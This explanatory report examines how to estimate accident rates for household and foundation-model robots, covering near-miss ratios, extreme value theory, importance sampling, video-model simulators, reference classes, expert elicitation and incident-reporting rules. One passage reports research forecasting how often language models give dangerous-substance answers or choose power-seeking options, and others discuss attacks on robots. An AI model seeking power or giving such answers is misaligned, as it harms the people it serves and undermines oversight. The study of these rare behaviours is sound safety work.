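| Slip, trip or fall on the level | about 17,800 | under 10 | over 1,900 |
| All kinds | 59,219 | 124 | about 480 |

The ratio for slips and trips is at least 14 times the ratio for falls from a height. Employers report only about half of the injuries they should, and the death figures include self-employed people but the injury figures don't. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a 14-fold difference.

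A robot fleet could therefore have fewer near misses and more injuries at the same time. Suppose its robots bump into people 1,000 times a month and spill hot liquid near someone 20 times. If one bump in 2,000 and one spill in 20 cause a serious injury, the fleet causes an average of 1.5 serious injuries a month. If a software update then halves the bumps and doubles the spills, near misses fall by 47% but serious injuries rise by 50%. An operator would have to count each kind of near miss separately and estimate how often each causes a serious injury.

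### What minor accidents predict

Minor accidents can still be a warning sign. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, followed 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012 and tested whether incidents in one year predicted a death at the same mine in the next. Each additional permanently disabling injury multiplied the odds of a death by 6.6. The multiplier was 1.19 for an injury without lost working days, 1.10 for an injury with lost or restricted days, and 1.08 for an incident that hurt nobody. Injuries without lost days therefore predicted deaths slightly better than the more serious injuries with lost or restricted days, the reverse of the order the triangle implies.

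Much of this predictive power came from the size of the mines, because a mine with more working hours has more incidents of every kind. After adjusting for hours and for the other incident types, Yorio and Moore found that each disabling injury multiplied the odds of a death by only 1.37, and each incident of the other types by 1.01 or 1.02. They found the triangle's pattern again when they grouped mines by total working days lost. Adjusted for hours, mines that lost more than 100 days had 2.7 times the odds of a death the next year compared with mines that lost none, while those that lost 1 to 16 days showed no clear difference. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), using data from the same regulator, also concludes that minor incidents can predict deaths at a mine, with significant caveats.

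The mines' totals don't form a triangle, because the law requires mines to report only certain incidents without an injury, such as roof falls and fires. The mines reported about 149,000 non-fatal injuries but only 22,140 such incidents.

### Extrapolating from close calls

A count of near misses treats a robot arm that passes 30 cm from a child's head the same as one that passes 1 cm away. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with the most extreme values in a sample, can use those distances to estimate the rate of collisions, even from data that contain none.

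For cars, the usual measure of closeness is post-encroachment time, the gap between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. A value of zero or less means a crash. As He and colleagues explain, analysts reverse the sign so that the closest encounter has the largest value, then take the maximum in each period. If the maxima settle into a stable pattern as the periods get longer, then according to theory that pattern must belong to one family of curves, the generalised extreme value distribution. Analysts fit a curve G from this family to the maxima, and the chance of a crash in one period is then 1 − G(0).

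The same steps could work for a robot arm that should never touch anyone:

1. Each day, record the smallest gap between the moving arm and a person.
2. Put a minus sign in front of it, so that 30 cm becomes −30 and contact becomes 0.
3. Fit the curve. In its simplest form, G(x) = exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/σ)), where μ is the typical daily value and σ measures the spread.
4. Calculate 1 − G(0), the chance of contact on any one day.

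With μ = −30 cm and σ = 4 cm, the daily probability of contact is about 0.00055, or one contact in 1,800 days. A few months of observation would replace several years of waiting for a contact.

However, the estimate is very sensitive to errors in the fit. If σ is 5 cm instead of 4, contact happens once in 400 days. The full version of the curve also has a third parameter, the shape, which determines how quickly the tail thins out. The simple form sets it to zero. A shape of +0.1 gives one contact in 270 days, and a shape of −0.1 gives one in about a million days. An error of 0.1 in the shape would not be unusual with 50 days of data.

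In road safety, *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation* (Songchitruksa and Tarko, 2006) compared such predictions with historical crash data and reported a promising relationship, though that doesn't make the estimates precise. He and colleagues caution that in most practical cases the data may not meet the theory's assumptions.

Extrapolating from near misses assumes that collisions are more extreme versions of close calls. For robots, that assumption can fail however much data is collected. A robot that sees people and steers around them may pass them at about 30 cm hundreds of times, but its collisions may come from the rare moments when it doesn't see someone at all. Those passes contain almost no information about the moments when it fails to see someone. Many household dangers also have no natural distance to measure because they are either present or not, such as a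 plastic bowl on a hot burner.

### Making danger common in simulation

Engineers can simulate as many dangerous moments as they like, but the raw results exaggerate the accident rate. Importance sampling corrects for this. As *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) explains, the tester draws dangerous cases more often than they occur naturally, then multiplies each result by a likelihood ratio, the case's natural probability divided by its probability in the test.

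Suppose a child is within reach in one kitchen task in 1,000, and the robot hits the child in 2% of those tasks. The true rate is 0.001 × 0.02, or one accident in 50,000 tasks, so a simulator that copied real life would need five million runs to produce 100 accidents. If the tester puts a child in half the runs, 10,000 runs are enough:

| | Runs | Accidents | Weight of each run | Weighted accidents |
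|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child within reach | 5,000 | 100 | 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002 | 0.2 |
| No child | 5,000 | 0 | 0.999 ÷ 0.5 = 1.998 | 0 |

Dividing 0.2 by 10,000 runs gives 0.00002, which is the true rate of one in 50,000.

The weights can also let one accident dominate the estimate. A single accident in the runs without a child would have added 1.998 to the total, ten times as much as the other 100 accidents together. Importance sampling therefore saves work only if the tester already knows roughly which conditions are dangerous.

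Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to choose when a surrounding car in simulated traffic should do something dangerous, such as cutting in. These cars otherwise behave like recorded human drivers. Ordinary training failed because almost every moment of driving is uneventful, and the network learns nothing from those moments. The team therefore discarded them, 99.3% of the total in one experiment, and trained on the rest.

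In the basic highway test, the self-driving car crashed in 0.32% of the accelerated runs, about 20,000 times as often as in simulated normal traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed. The accelerated method was about 2,100 times faster, needing about 91,000 runs to reach the same precision as 190 million runs in normal traffic. The speed-up is smaller than the increase in crashes because the crashes carry unequal weights, so each one is less informative on average. At a simulated German roundabout, the method was about 2,400 times faster. The team also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks, and reports overall speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times.

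The agreement is good evidence that the weighting works. But the team compared its results with its own simulation of normal traffic, in which the car crashed about 37 times in 234 million runs. The highway experiment didn't test whether that simulation produced crashes as often as real roads do.

### Who supplies the natural frequency?

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (October 2026) notes that a simulator built from recorded driving may get the frequency of dangerous events wrong, because the recordings contain so few. It therefore adjusts how often simulated drivers make each kind of error until the simulated crashes match real statistics. This assumes that doubling the rate of an error doubles the crashes it causes. *Part II* (October 2026) compares the simulated crashes with Michigan records from 2016 to 2021 and finds a similar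 mix of crash types and road layouts. If the simulator was adjusted to match those same statistics, the similarity shows that the adjustment worked, but not that the simulator can predict crashes it wasn't fitted to.

Car simulations can at least be fitted to crash statistics. In the kitchen example, the simulator supplied only the 2%, which combines the robot's failure to avoid the child with the chance of harm. The tester had to enter the context probability p, which was one in 1,000. If a child is actually within reach in one task in 100, the true accident rate is ten times the estimate, and running more simulations would not reveal the error.

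He and colleagues include this kind of error in their case for "provable probabilistic safety". They argue that engineers can't prove a household robot safe in every situation, because there are too many situations to check. Simulation alone is feasible but can understate the risk. They propose proving instead that the failure rate is below an agreed limit, and then lowering the limit over time. Engineers would first prove the robot safe in whatever situations formal mathematics can handle. For the rest, it is enough to show that:

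**measured failure rate + sampling error + robot error + environment error < limit**

Sampling error comes from running a finite number of tests, so more runs reduce it. More runs don't reduce robot error, which comes from differences between the simulated robot and the real one, or environment error, which comes from the same kind of differences in the surroundings.

Their example limit for robots that handle objects is one failure in 10,000 items, or 10 in 100,000. If each kitchen task counts as one item, the measured rate of 2 in 100,000 is well below that limit. But if p could be as high as one in 100, the environment error could be 18 in 100,000, and the proof fails. Even with no other errors, the proof would require showing that p is below one in 200.

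For conditions that depend on the robot's behaviour, He and colleagues suggest assuming a reasonable worst case. That would avoid having to estimate a frequency, but in a kitchen it might mean assuming that a child is always within reach. The accident rate would then be 2%, 200 times the limit. Yet some conditions do depend on the robot. In Linyi, children climbed over a cordon to touch the robots, so a survey of the mall before the robots arrived would have underestimated p.

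He et al. acknowledge that the environment error is hard to calculate. Their framework is a useful list of what a safety claim must include, but it doesn't provide the frequency with which deployed robots meet unintended danger.

### Simulators that learn from video

A kitchen is harder to simulate than traffic because it contains cloth, liquids and thousands of different items, while simulated traffic needs only a few kinds of moving object. Robotics researchers have therefore begun to use video models as simulators. The model controlling the robot takes an image and outputs a movement, the video model generates what the cameras would record next, and the cycle repeats.

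*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind report, compared such predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a model that controls a two-armed robot. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. It also predicted fairly well which changes to a scene would reduce success the most. For one version, the correlation between predicted and real success across four kinds of change was 0.86, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship.

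The team then used image editing to add hazards to scenes. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand on its way to the block. It also closed a laptop with scissors lying inside when told to close the laptop. The researchers rebuilt both scenes with real props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way. Simulation let the team find these dangerous-context events before anyone got hurt, but like benchmark scores, they don't give a rate, because the team chose the hazards.

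Later papers report closer agreement between simulated and real scores. *RoboWorld* (2026) used simulation to repeat an existing real-world comparison of eight robot models. Its scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the real ones and took 100 hours of processor time. *WorldEval* (2025) also found a strong correlation, based on more than 1,000 real trials. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found a strong correlation on all four of its tasks, but scores were slightly higher in simulation than in reality. The Google DeepMind report found the opposite bias, so no single correction would fit both.

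A high correlation is enough for choosing between models but not for estimating an accident rate. Suppose three robots succeed in 99%, 98% and 96% of real tasks, and a simulator predicts 89%, 88% and 86%. The correlation is perfect, yet the simulator puts the first robot's failure rate at 11% instead of 1%. The real trials are also too few to check rare failures. *Interactive World Simulator* used 20 starting positions per task. By the rule of three, even 20 successes out of 20 would show only that the failure rate is below about 15%.

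Choromanski and colleagues' video-model runs lasted eight seconds, too short for many household situations, such as a toddler wandering in while the robot is cooking. Contact with small objects was often unrealistic, and in one run a new object appeared from nowhere. A simulated accident could therefore be a fault in the video, so it is worth repeating with real props.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

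Companies that release language models face a similar problem, since a test of 1,000 questions can miss behaviour that appears once in 100,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) adapts extreme value theory to this problem. A model's answers vary between attempts, so each question has some probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, even if the first answer looks fine. The researchers estimate this probability for every question in a small sample, fit a line to the ten highest values on a suitable scale, and extend the line to larger numbers of questions.

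On that scale, the natural logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. If the riskiest question in 100 has a 1% chance of producing the behaviour and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 5% chance, the logarithms are −4.6 and −3.0, a ratio of 0.65. Applying that ratio twice more gives −1.95 and −1.27, so the forecast is 14% for the riskiest question in 10,000 and 28% for the riskiest in 100,000.

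Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about how to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The share was 72% across a wider range of sample sizes. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions instead of only the riskiest. The researchers also used the method to forecast how often different background instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking answers in multiple-choice tests.

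The same approach could help with robots. Researchers could run a robot model many times on each of 1,000 ordinary scenes, estimate its chance of an unsafe act in each, and use those estimates to forecast the chance in the worst of 100,000 scenes. A learned simulator would make so many runs practical, although its errors would carry over into the forecast. The scenes would have to be a random sample from the places where the robot will work. Jones and colleagues assume that test questions and real ones come from the same source, and they did not study what happens when the sources differ. They suggest drawing test questions from past queries or a small trial release, which for a robot would mean recording instructions and scenes in real homes.

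An estimate that is accurate to within a factor of ten is enough for some decisions. If Failure First's ratio of 60 accidental unsafe acts to one successful attack were off by up to a factor of ten, the true ratio would be between 6 and 600, and accidental unsafe acts would still outnumber successful attacks. But an insurer whose estimate of claims was too low by a factor of ten could charge $4,000 a year for a robot that costs $40,000 a year in claims.

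## What can be estimated today?

Failure First's Report 131 is the only known attempt to estimate the context probability p from data. It looked for figures to replace the assumptions behind Failure First's 60-to-1 ratio. Its calculations don't support its conclusion that, for foundation-model robots in changing surroundings, p is between 0.003 and 0.03, a range that includes the original guess of 0.01.

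### Three routes to p

| Route | Starting figure | Assumption that drives the result | Resulting p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries | 77 severe accidents in 8.7 billion robot-hours | Safeguards stop 99.9% of dangers | 0.00000015 |
| Mining | 3.2 incidents per million tonnes hauled | A truck hauls 3,600 tonnes an hour, and safeguards stop 90% of dangers | 0.012 |
| Human error | Error rates for nuclear plant operators | An operator's error rate equals p | 0.003 to 0.05 |

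Report 131 estimates an injury rate from the 77 accidents in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*. It assumes that 310,000 American robots worked 4,000 hours a year for seven years, which gives about nine severe injuries per billion robot-hours. Multiplying that rate by 1,000 to include the dangers that safeguards stopped, then dividing by 60 operations an hour, gives a p of 1.5 in 10 million.

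The numerator and denominator of this fraction cover different sets of robots. Federal enforcement covers only about half of American workers, as AIHA notes, while Orr & Reno's *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots* gives 310,000 as the number of robots in factories nationwide. But 23 of the 77 accidents involved mobile robots, which the 310,000 probably leaves out. Removing those 23 and doubling the remaining 54 to account for the other half of workers gives 108 accidents, which raises p by only about 40%.

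The 99.9% figure matters far more, and Report 131 does not base it on any measurement. The estimate of p would be ten times lower at 99% and ten times higher at 99.99%. The calculation also leaves out h, the chance that an unsafe act does harm, so it assumes that every danger that gets past the safeguards causes a severe injury. If only one in 100 did, p would be 100 times higher.

*Mining.* At 3.2 incidents per million tonnes, a truck hauling 3,600 tonnes an hour would have 0.012 incidents an hour. Report 131 divides this by ten instructions an hour, then multiplies by ten to account for dangers that safeguards stopped, so its estimate of p is also 0.012. But the report also says a truck carries about 300 tonnes and completes two to four cycles an hour, which is 600 to 1,200 tonnes and gives a p between 0.002 and 0.004. Its appendix repeats the calculation with 1,000 tonnes and 30 instructions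 an hour and gets 0.001, about a tenth of the figure in the main text.

The higher tonnage also conflicts with operating experience because it implies about 11,500 incidents per million truck-hours. That is 13 times the rate for driverless trucks at BHP's Jimblebar mine, where the count included minor damage. Report 131 credits the 3.2 figure to a 2024 safety report by the New South Wales regulator but gives no page or table.

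*Human error.* The third route uses THERP, a technique that Swain and Guttmann (1980) describe in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. O'Reilly's *Quantifying Human Error Probability (HEP)* defines human error probability as the chance of an error when someone performs a task. Report 131 gives probabilities of 0.003 for choosing the wrong control from several similar ones and 0.01 to 0.03 for skipping a step when there is no checklist.

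That isn't p, because an owner can endanger someone without making an error in THERP's sense, for example by asking a robot to close the oven while a toddler's hand is on the door frame. An owner who asks for the wrong cup has made an error but endangered nobody. Specialists in human error also distinguish error from danger. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course by Kelly and Boring (2009) for the US nuclear regulator, teaches a method called ATHEANA, in which analysts look for "error-forcing contexts", conditions that make unsafe actions more likely, before they estimate the chance of an error.

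Report 131 describes the THERP figures as empirically derived and treats their agreement with its guess of 0.01 as noteworthy. However, a National Academies report cites the THERP handbook as an example of research on eliciting expert judgment. Agreement between judgments about control rooms and a guess about robots is weak evidence that either is right.

Error tables are better for estimating s, the share of dangers that somebody or something stops. SPAR-H, which Kelly and Boring also teach, starts from a 1% chance that an operator fails to diagnose a problem. The analyst multiplies this by 10 if there is barely enough time and by 2 if stress is high. Under both conditions, a supervisor watching a robot would miss about 20% of dangers. The multipliers come from nuclear plants, so this is only a rough starting point.

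Report 131 excludes the injury result because fenced robots differ too much from foundation-model robots. This is reasonable, but the remaining evidence gives little support for the range of 0.003 to 0.03. The corrected mining figure lies mostly below 0.003 or just above it, so the range depends mainly on the error tables, which don't measure p. Failure First does state that nobody has measured any of the model's inputs and that it has "informed estimates, not measurements".

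### Two sets of ratios

Report 131 also recalculates the ratio of accidental unsafe acts to successful attacks. Its summary gives a range of 1.5 to 18,000, with a central estimate between 30 and 100, but the calculations in its main text give a range of 0.005 to 300,000, with a central estimate of 600. The 18,000 is an arithmetic error, since the inputs listed beside it give 180,000.

According to the summary, the ratio falls below 10 only for a little-used robot under sustained attack. But the main text gives a ratio of 5 for a mining truck at the original default of one attempted attack per 100 hours. The central estimate rose from 60 to 600 because Failure First cut that default rate by a factor of ten. Failure First acknowledges that it has no data on attacks against deployed robots.

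The estimate of p from injuries, 1.5 in 10 million, would reverse the conclusion. With the original defaults for everything else, successful attacks would outnumber accidental unsafe acts by about 1,100 to 1. Even with the lowest attack rate that Report 131 considers for a warehouse, the two would be about equal. The three routes give values of p on both sides of the break-even value of 1 in 6,000, so the conclusion depends on which route is used.

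### 120,000 unsafe acts a year

A simpler test is to calculate how many unsafe acts the default p of 0.01 implies. With Failure First's other defaults, a robot would commit 0.06 unsafe acts an hour. A fleet of 1,000 robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, would commit 120,000 a year, or about one per robot every two working days.

For 120,000 such acts a year to go unnoticed, nearly all of them would have to be harmless, or nearly all of the injuries would have to go unrecorded. If one act in 1,000 hurt somebody, the fleet would injure 120 people a year, and 119 of those injuries would have to go unreported to keep the known total at one. If every injury became known, the total would stay at one only if one act in 120,000 hurt somebody. Unrecorded near misses are much more plausible, because most operators have no reason to log an arm that swings through an empty space.

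Humanoids provide a rough check on the default. If they worked between 3.7 million and 58 million hours in 2026, the default implies between 220,000 and 3.5 million unsafe acts. Four injuries had reached the press or a public database by October, so at most about one act in 55,000 could have both hurt someone and become public. Most of these humanoids perform stored movements and probably receive far fewer than 60 instructions an hour, which explains some of the gap. But the default implies so many unseen events that it is probably too high for the robots in use now.

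Report 131 does a similar calculation for the world's 4.66 million industrial robots. With p at 0.001 and safeguards that stop 99% of dangers, it estimates 5.6 million "safety-relevant events" a year. The United States has about 7% of those robots, so its share would be about 370,000 events. American employers report about ten severe robot accidents a year, or perhaps 20 if the federal reports covered everyone. Even with 20, only about one event in 19,000 would cause a severe injury.

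### Choosing reference classes

A forecaster with no direct data can start from a reference class, a group of past cases similar enough to supply a first estimate. Planners do this when they predict a railway's cost from the costs of earlier ones. The estimate depends largely on the class chosen, so it is safer to use several classes and see how much their estimates differ.

The example below illustrates the method, using several assumed inputs to estimate injuries per million robot-hours for foundation-model robots working among untrained people. It starts with injuries rather than p because existing records cover injuries.

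| Reference class | Calculation | Injuries per million hours | Main difference from a robot in a home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory robots | 220 injuries a year ÷ 1.24 billion robot-hours | 0.2 | Fences keep people away |
| Show humanoids | 4 public injuries ÷ 15 million hours, × 10 | 3 | The robot repeats stored movements |
| Robotaxis | 0.67 injury crashes per million miles × 15 mph | 10 | A car is heavier and faster, and other drivers hit it |

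The 220 is ten times the number of Ohio workers who filed claims each year for being struck, caught or squeezed (about 22), because Ohio's insurer covers roughly a tenth of the country's robot injuries. The hours come from Report 131 and are probably too high for the early years of the Ohio data, when there were fewer robots. For the humanoids, 15 million hours is the middle of the range above on a logarithmic scale, and the tenfold increase assumes one injury in ten becomes public. The robotaxis' average speed is also an assumption.

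Driverless mining trucks are another candidate, but the example omits them because their safety figure is the manufacturer's own and comes second-hand. OpenAutonomy's *When Robots Collide* (2025), an article on an industry website, relays Caterpillar's statement that its trucks have driven 90 million miles without an injury that made a worker miss work. At 15 mph, that is six million hours, and the rule of three puts the rate below 0.5 per million hours. This is at least 20 times lower than the robotaxi rate. Some of the gap comes from the definitions, because a sore neck can count as a crash injury even if nobody misses work. But much of it must come from the surroundings, since mines keep the public out.

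Some collections of incidents can't serve as a reference class. Wen (2026), in *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, gathered 126 hazardous humanoid events from research papers, industrial demonstrations and online videos, along with 241 warning signs such as a slipping foot or a weakening grip. Falls onto a person were the most common type of event, at 14%, but the collection can't be used to calculate a rate because it lacks hours of use. Wen's model also estimates the chance of an accident at about 80% once three different warning signs appear together. The data contain only sequences that ended in a hazard, so checking that figure would require counting the times when three signs appeared and nothing happened.

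### Widening and combining

Ohio's factory figure is based on 445 claims and Waymo's on about 183 injury crashes, so each rate is fairly precise for its own setting, but not for a kitchen. One way to allow for this is to treat each class as if it contained a single injury. That gives rates of one injury in 5 million hours for the factory class, one in 333,000 for humanoids, and one in 100,000 for robotaxis.

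The gamma–Poisson model turns such figures into a forecast. It combines the Poisson process with a gamma distribution, which describes uncertainty about the rate itself. A gamma distribution has two settings, a and b, which work like a injuries already seen in b hours. After k more injuries in N more hours, the forecaster simply adds them:

**estimated rate = (a + k) ÷ (b + N)**

With a = 1, the distribution is wide. For the robotaxi class, 90% of the probability lies between 0.5 and 30 injuries per million hours, and the upper limit is 58 times the lower one before rounding.

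The forecaster then gives each class a weight, here one-third. The combined estimate has an average of 4.4 injuries per million robot-hours and a 90% range of 0.03 to 19. For 1,000 robots each working 2,000 hours a year, the 90% range is equivalent to between one injury every 17 years and 38 injuries a year.

New robot-hours change both the estimate within each class and the weights of the classes. A class gains weight if the new evidence was likely under it. With a = 1, a class's probability of no injuries in N hours is b ÷ (b + N). For a million hours, this is 83% for factory robots, 25% for show humanoids and 9% for robotaxis. Dividing each probability by the sum of the three gives the new weights.

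| New evidence | Weight on factory robots | Weight on show humanoids | Weight on robotaxis | Average, per million hours | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% | 4.4 | 0.03 to 19 |
| 1 million hours, no injuries | 71% | 21% | 8% | 0.35 | 0.01 to 1.4 |
| 1 million hours, 3 injuries | 2% | 59% | 38% | 3.2 | 0.95 to 6.4 |

The fleet of 1,000 would take six months to work a million hours. If it injured nobody in that time, the rule of three alone would put the upper limit on the injury rate at 3 per million hours, and adding the reference classes would lower it to 1.4. Three injuries would nearly rule out that these robots are as safe as fenced ones.

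The starting estimate depends heavily on the inputs. Without the robotaxis, the average falls from 4.4 to 1.6. If only one humanoid injury in 100 becomes public instead of one in ten, the average rises to about 12. A forecaster who thinks a software update makes old experience half as relevant can halve both a and b in each class, which keeps the class's average and widens its range.

Even this wide range is useful to an insurer. If an injury costs $20,000, expected claims are about $180 per robot per year at the average rate, and range from about $1 to $760. Failure First's defaults gave $240,000, assuming one unsafe act in ten injures someone.

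The range constrains p much less, because working backwards from injuries requires values for λ, s and h. With 60 instructions an hour, s = 0.90 and h = 0.1, p would be between 1 in 20 million and 1 in 32,000, so attacks would be more frequent than unintended danger at Failure First's default attack rate. If h were 0.001, p would be between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 320, and either could be more frequent.

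### Testing the experts before trusting them

Somebody still has to judge how closely a home resembles a factory, or how many injuries are never made public. Roger Cooke's Classical Model, a method for structured expert judgment, tests the people who make such judgments and weights their answers by how well they do on the test.

Experts answer two sets of questions. The first is about the unknown quantities, such as h for a kitchen robot. The second is made up of calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the experts don't. For robots, a calibration question might be how many emergency stops a particular warehouse fleet logged last month. For each quantity, an expert typically gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

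The analyst then calculates two scores for each expert. Statistical accuracy measures how believable the expert's ranges are given the true answers. If seven of ten answers fall outside an expert's 90% ranges, the score is close to zero, because this would happen only about once in 110,000 attempts if the ranges were sound. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. The analyst multiplies the two scores to weight each expert, and experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight.

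Accuracy dominates the product because it varies much more than the information score. If one expert has an accuracy of 0.4 and an information score of 1, and another has 0.002 and 3, their products are 0.4 and 0.006. The first, more cautious expert gets over 98% of the weight.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reviewed 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions. Weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 32 of the studies, but that comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result. When Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the questions and judged them on the rest, performance weighting won in 26 of 33. If the two approaches were equally good, a result like that would occur about one time in 1,000.

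The weighted answers did better in that fairer test because their ranges were narrower. They were twice as informative as the equal-weight answers, but their statistical accuracy was about 75% as high. A regulator who mainly fears overconfidence might therefore prefer equal weights. Tests on the real targets are also rare, because people turn to experts for quantities that nobody can observe.

Testing experts matters because less than a third of those in these studies were statistically accurate, according to Colson and Cooke (2018) in *Expert elicitation*. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, extended the database to 49 studies and tested whether luck could explain the differences between experts. When they randomly scrambled the panels' answers, the differences were smaller than in the real panels.

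The estimate also depends on how an analyst combines the experts' answers. Suppose one expert estimates an injury rate of 1 to 3 per million hours and another estimates 20 to 60. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 10.5 to 31.5, which excludes every rate the first expert considers likely. Averaging the probabilities they assign to each rate gives weight to both ranges. Colson and Cooke report that averaging the ends of ranges produced statistically inaccurate answers in 18 of the 33 studies.

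Hanea and Nane call the method fairly demanding in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. Few people know about both household accidents and robot models. Some researchers have therefore turned to AI models as substitute experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses both human and simulated panels to fill in its risk models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants worried that simulated panels lack empirical validation, but wanted to assess them because human experts are scarce and expensive.

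*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested such panels on questions with known answers. Five simulated experts predicted how often AI agents would succeed at cybersecurity tasks, given the results of other agents. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the predictions had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates and an average error of about five percentage points. But the experts' stated ranges contained the true rate only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test. Without the names of the agents and the tests, the predictions were close to worthless.

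An error of five percentage points is small for a success rate of 40% but far too large for estimating a p that might be 1 in 6,000. The simulated panels also differed most from human ones on long-range projections and open-ended counts, and the number of injuries a new kind of robot will cause is that kind of quantity. Forecasters should test AI panels on calibration questions about rare accidents before using them. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to groups of AI models and found that they gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, partly because the calibration questions identified unreliable models.

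## Who could collect the missing data, and what would they have to record?

Forecasters have to use factory records and expert panels because the companies that run robots publish little of what their machines record. A foundation-model robot receives each instruction in digital form and photographs the scene before it acts, so every such robot holds the evidence for p, at least briefly. Several organisations each hold part of the evidence about the later steps.

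| Holder | Can usually see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Makers | Instructions per hour (λ), software versions, stops, and the scene if the robot uploads video (p and part of s) | Injuries that nobody tells them about, robots kept offline |
| Employers and other operators | People stepping in (part of s), near misses, injuries on site | Why the model moved as it did |
| Insurers | Claims, their cost, and how long each robot was insured | Near misses and injuries too small to claim for |
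| Hospitals | Injuries and their severity | Harmless unsafe acts, hours of use, often whether a robot was involved |
| Regulators | Whatever the law makes others report | Everything else |

Estimating some factors requires data from two sources. To estimate h, the chance that an unsafe act does harm, an analyst needs the maker's count of unsafe acts and injury records from hospitals or insurers. If a maker's logs contain 5,000 unsafe acts in a year and 25 of them match an injury record, h is 0.5%. The robot's serial number and the time would be enough to match the records. The European Union's Machinery Regulation already requires makers to mark machines with a serial number or similar identifier.

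### Reporting duties in late 2026

The table lists the main duties that could apply to robots other than cars. None of them requires anyone to report operating hours.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Near misses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (not yet in effect for robots) | Death, or serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days, or 10 for a death | No |
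| EU Machinery Regulation, makers (from 20 January 2027) | A machine that breaks the regulation and presents a risk | Immediately | No |
| EU Machinery Regulation, national governments | Known accidents and serious "close calls" | Every five years | Yes |
| EU General Product Safety Regulation | An accident caused by a consumer product | Without undue delay | No |
| US workplace rules | A worker's death, hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye | 8 hours for a death, otherwise 24 | No |
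| US consumer-product law | Evidence of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or of an unreasonable risk of serious injury | 24 hours | If they reveal such a danger |
| China's consumer-product recall rules | A product that has caused or may cause death or serious injury | 2 working days | If they reveal such a danger |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents (European Commission, *Article 73*). The definition covers "an incident or malfunctioning" that leads to serious harm, so a robot that injures someone without malfunctioning could qualify (reproduced in Springlex, *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*). But the provider has to report only after it establishes a link between the AI and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, so the company judges whether its own system was involved. The law firm DLA Piper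 (2025) notes that companies have criticised many of the definition's terms as vague.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since moved robots to a different law. It took effect on 27 July and removed machinery from the part of the AI Act where Article 73 applies directly, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* points out that their effect depends on texts the Commission has yet to produce. The Omnibus also postponed the rules that define high-risk systems, to December 2027 for uses such as employment and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, but it did not postpone Article 73 itself.

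The European Union's Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, according to CEGate's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. Machines with self-evolving behaviour will have to be able to record the decisions of their software-based safety systems and keep the data for a year. Makers must also keep a log of safety-software versions for five years. These records are useful for measuring s, but the EU requires them "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine when an authority asks. Researchers have no right to see them, and they need not include the hours the robot worked.

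The same regulation requires national governments to send the Commission data on accidents and close calls, starting in July 2025. The Commission uses the data to decide which machines need stricter checks, and it must consider how often and how long people are exposed to each hazard. But governments don't have to report hours of use. They can report only the close calls they hear about, and manufacturers aren't required to tell them about any.

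The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation has applied to consumer products since December 2024. Under official EU guidelines, makers must report an accident as soon as they know their product caused it. This duty probably covers household robots. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)346* reproduces the original proposal's explanation that products with their own EU safety law are exempt from most of the regulation's duties for companies, but that some other provisions should still apply to them.

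*American workplaces.* The time limits come from eCFR's *Reporting fatalities, hospitalizations, amputations, and losses of an eye*. OSHA's *Reporting Fatalities and Severe Injuries/Illnesses* adds that a hospital admission counts only within 24 hours of the incident. Employers filed 9,034 severe-injury reports in 2024, according to AIHA, so the ten or so robot accidents a year in these files are about one report in 900. The rule covers employees but not spectators, so none of the four humanoid accidents listed earlier as likely dangerous-context events, all of which injured children, would have triggered a report.

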